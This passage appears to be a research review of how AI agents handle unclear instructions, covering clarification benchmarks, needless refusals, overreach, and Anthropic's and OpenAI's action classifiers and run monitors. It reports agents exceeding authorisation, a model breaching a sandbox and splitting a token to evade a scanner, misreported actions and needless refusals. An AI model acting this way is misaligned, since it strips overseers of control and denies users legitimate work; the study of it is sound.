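The two sides also make different predictions about training. If resistance comes from the pursuit of goals, it should increase as developers reward agents more heavily for finishing long tasks, unless something in the training counteracts it. If it comes mainly from unclear instructions, it should decrease as models get better at working out what people mean. Researchers could test these predictions by training copies of one model on long tasks for different amounts of time and sending each copy the same verified requests to stop.

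## How current AI agents act when instructions are unclear

A request to stop is usually easy to understand, but many ordinary instructions are unclear because people leave out what they take for granted or haven't thought about. A server's owner who writes "free up some space" hasn't said how much space is enough, which files matter or whether the agent may touch the backups. The agent can ask, guess, refuse or do something the owner never authorised.

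| Response | What researchers usually count |
|---|---|
| Asking | Runs with at least one question, and questions about something the user really left out |
| Guessing | Success lost when the agent gets a partial instruction instead of a full one |
| Needless refusal | Legitimate requests that the model declines |
| Overreach | Runs in which the agent takes an action outside what the user authorised |

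Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, counts a question as unnecessary if the task already contains the answer. An agent can overreach without causing any damage, even while completing its task perfectly. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) therefore calls overreach a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since users rarely list everything that is off limits.

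### How often agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed information from descriptions of software bugs and tested whether agents noticed the gap, asked about it and used the answer. Agents that could interact with a simulated user did up to 74 per cent better than agents that could not. More recent tests are stricter about what counts as a good question. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), annotators remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information in each task, and the agent gets an answer only if it asks specifically about one of them.

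Models differ widely in how often they ask the user for clarification when left to decide for themselves. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of incomplete office tasks in a simulated company, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their actions, by which point a server agent might already have moved half the database.

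Newer models still seldom ask when users leave out requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. These users left out requirements mostly when they wanted information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked a clarifying question in more than 5 per cent of such cases. When users wanted an action taken, agents asked in 78 per cent of cases where the user had requested to review it first, and in 16 per cent where the user had told them to go ahead. Much of this asking therefore followed an instruction and does not show that the agents had noticed a missing requirement.

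The models also mostly asked about the wrong things. Of their 609 questions, 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated, and 23 per cent were unrelated to any requirement. *PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task with and without a question, and found that four models did better when they asked and five did worse. The simulated users were part of the problem, because 9 per cent of their answers contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others.

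### How much the answers help

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of asking under better conditions. Its 100 tasks came from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and questioned an AI model playing the client, which knew the full requirements. Another model checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. The agent then wrote the software, which had to pass every acceptance test.

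Li and colleagues tested nine models this way. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 per cent of tasks. They also ran two of the cheaper models under other conditions.

| What the agent could find out | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

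Asking questions accounted for most of the improvement from near-total failure to moderate success. But the agents did not ask enough. They could ask as many questions as they liked, yet on average they stopped after uncovering between 34 and 54 per cent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The instructions also told them to clarify the job first, so the results measure how well agents can ask questions but not whether they would do so unprompted.

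Surprisingly, the models did worse when they could keep asking while they worked. Li and colleagues suggest that each new answer may conflict with assumptions already built into the code, and that the agents then confuse old assumptions with current requirements. If that is right, a longer conversation helps only an agent that can revise its earlier work. The result is another reason for a server agent to consult the owner before it starts moving a database.

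Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary, and an agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later requirements from the project. In one example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries payments. According to the logs, a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen this problem, so asking them wouldn't help.

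Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the agent could discover every requirement by reading files or running experiments, even when the instruction stated only some of them. Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Allowing four submissions, with feedback on what had gone wrong after each, did not close the gap. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, instead of as a complete specification, recovered part of the loss. Assistance games start from the same idea, but these models did not act on it reliably even when told to.

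### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, rather than benchmark tasks that researchers have deliberately made incomplete. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

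| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
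| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action beforehand to watching and stepping in. The figures are consistent with that, but they could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often.

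The records don't establish whether Claude stopped at the right moments. An agent that asked ten trivial questions and then deleted the wrong folder would look careful if judged by how often it paused. A person who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied or may not be watching. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the person supplied context or corrections. Some of these may have answered questions Claude should have asked, but the categories don't separate them out. Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons, and acknowledges that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude asks.

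Anthropic also examined a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that developers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some of those 8,000 may have been simulations, and developers may have checked others in ways that Anthropic couldn't see.

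### Needless refusals and needless questions

Refusal rates depend heavily on the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a group of models the same biology research prompts, some harmless and others potentially dangerous. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6 per cent for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9 per cent for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not consistently increase with risk. These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would refuse office work, because the test used single prompts and developers guard biology more closely than most subjects.

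However, agents sometimes refuse ordinary work. While preparing *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, researchers found that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted outside code. It sought to check them for malware and refused to edit them, so it made no progress. The researchers added a general note to the prompt for all models to prevent this. They do not report how often this happened, so the case shows only that the problem occurs.

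Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the earlier concern that people stop reading an agent's questions when it asks too many. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to take a single action, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented. Most single actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

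Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than people protecting their own files. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people become more likely to miss a dangerous request as they see more routine ones.

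### Overreach in ordinary work

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions and expands them into 286 tasks. For each task, it specifies what counts as finishing and which actions the user has not authorised. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix, so it would get full marks on a test that checked only whether it completed the task.

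One study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in 6,864 runs, using two levels of reasoning effort and three software frameworks. Every task had an authorised way to finish, but no technical barrier prevented the unauthorised action. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across combinations of model, effort and framework.

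More reasoning made no significant difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task or its surroundings (23.5 per cent) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 per cent). Agents also overstepped about as often whether or not the unauthorised action did direct harm. It seems that training models to avoid harmful actions doesn't necessarily teach them to notice the limits of what a user has authorised.

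Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. The link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But asking may not explain the lower rate, because the researchers did not randomly assign agents to ask, and an agent may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to see. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about one in seven runs.

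*SNARE* (2026) found a nearly identical rate in coding work, with agents taking unauthorised extra actions in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. Both sets of researchers chose situations likely to lead an agent to overstep, so the agreement means less than it seems to, and neither figure estimates how often agents overstep in everyday use.

Clearly stating an agent's limits can greatly reduce overreach. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which removing the statement of what the agent was authorised to do from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of overreach from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent. The review concludes that the agent was responding to the sentence itself instead of working out the limits from the task. A simpler explanation is that the statement supplied information the agent needed.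 On either account, the agent depends on the user to set the limits, and *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely ask about limits when the user leaves them unclear.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an experimental model, built to work for very long periods, that disregarded a clear limit on where to post its work. The company had told it to post its results on a public programming challenge only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the challenge's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the challenge's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point.

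OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The damage was slight, but nobody could make the result private again. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program was running. It wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

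In September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Poor reporting makes overreach harder to correct because owners can't object to actions they don't know about.

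Outsiders have little way of knowing how common such cases are. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. A company may publish more incidents only because it looks harder for them.

### When Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems make an agent stop

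Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. It no longer relies on the model's judgement or the user's attention alone. Since August 2026, most individual and team users of Claude Code have had "auto mode" by default, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action before it happens:

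1. Safe actions go ahead without a request for permission.
2. The classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.
3. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval of each action.

The classifier is never supposed to approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside site. For commands that could discard unsaved work, it first checks what would be lost. It resembles the shields described earlier, but relies on a model's judgement instead of a fixed list.

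In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, including all but six of the 143 that the testers rejected. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped just under 90 per cent, so the testers added almost nothing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and it does not report how many safe actions the classifier blocks by mistake. It still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems, which would include the deletion at PocketOS.

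OpenAI found with a long-running model that checking actions one at a time can miss a problem, because steps such as splitting an access token and joining two pieces of text may each look harmless. It therefore added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's models also remembered instructions less well during long runs, so it trained the new model to remember them better.

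When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. They still missed some, including a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The model issued that command because some programs were stuck, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI judged all the missed cases low-severity. It describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less often.

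### Whether less overreach means more caution

Suppose the server agent considers 1,000 actions, 20 of which need the owner's permission, and asks whenever an action looks risky enough. With a high threshold for asking, it might ask 50 questions and catch 10 of the 20. Lowering the threshold might lead it to ask 300 questions and catch 18, which prevents eight more unauthorised actions but adds 242 needless questions. If the agent became better at recognising which actions need permission, it might catch the same 18 with only 40 questions. It would then take fewer unauthorised actions and ask fewer needless questions than it did with the high threshold.

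The change in GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior looks like a change of threshold. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", or slackening when a task gets hard, but had become worse at staying within its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off for "anything regarding safety and alignment". Similarly, the persistence that let the long-running model solve hard problems also let it find a way out of its sandbox.

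Current agents also make both kinds of error because they judge poorly. In *PersonaCUABench*, they rarely asked about what users had left out, yet more than half of their questions concerned things users had already said. Making agents more willing to ask would not fix this, but better judgement might, and it need not make them less useful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about 95 per cent of its tasks and overstepped least often overall, even though Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user more often.

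Comparisons between models can't show what would happen if a developer made one of them more cautious. To find out, researchers would have to vary one model's training and measure overreach, needless questions and unfinished work on the same tasks. Most of the benchmarks described here focus on only some of these outcomes.
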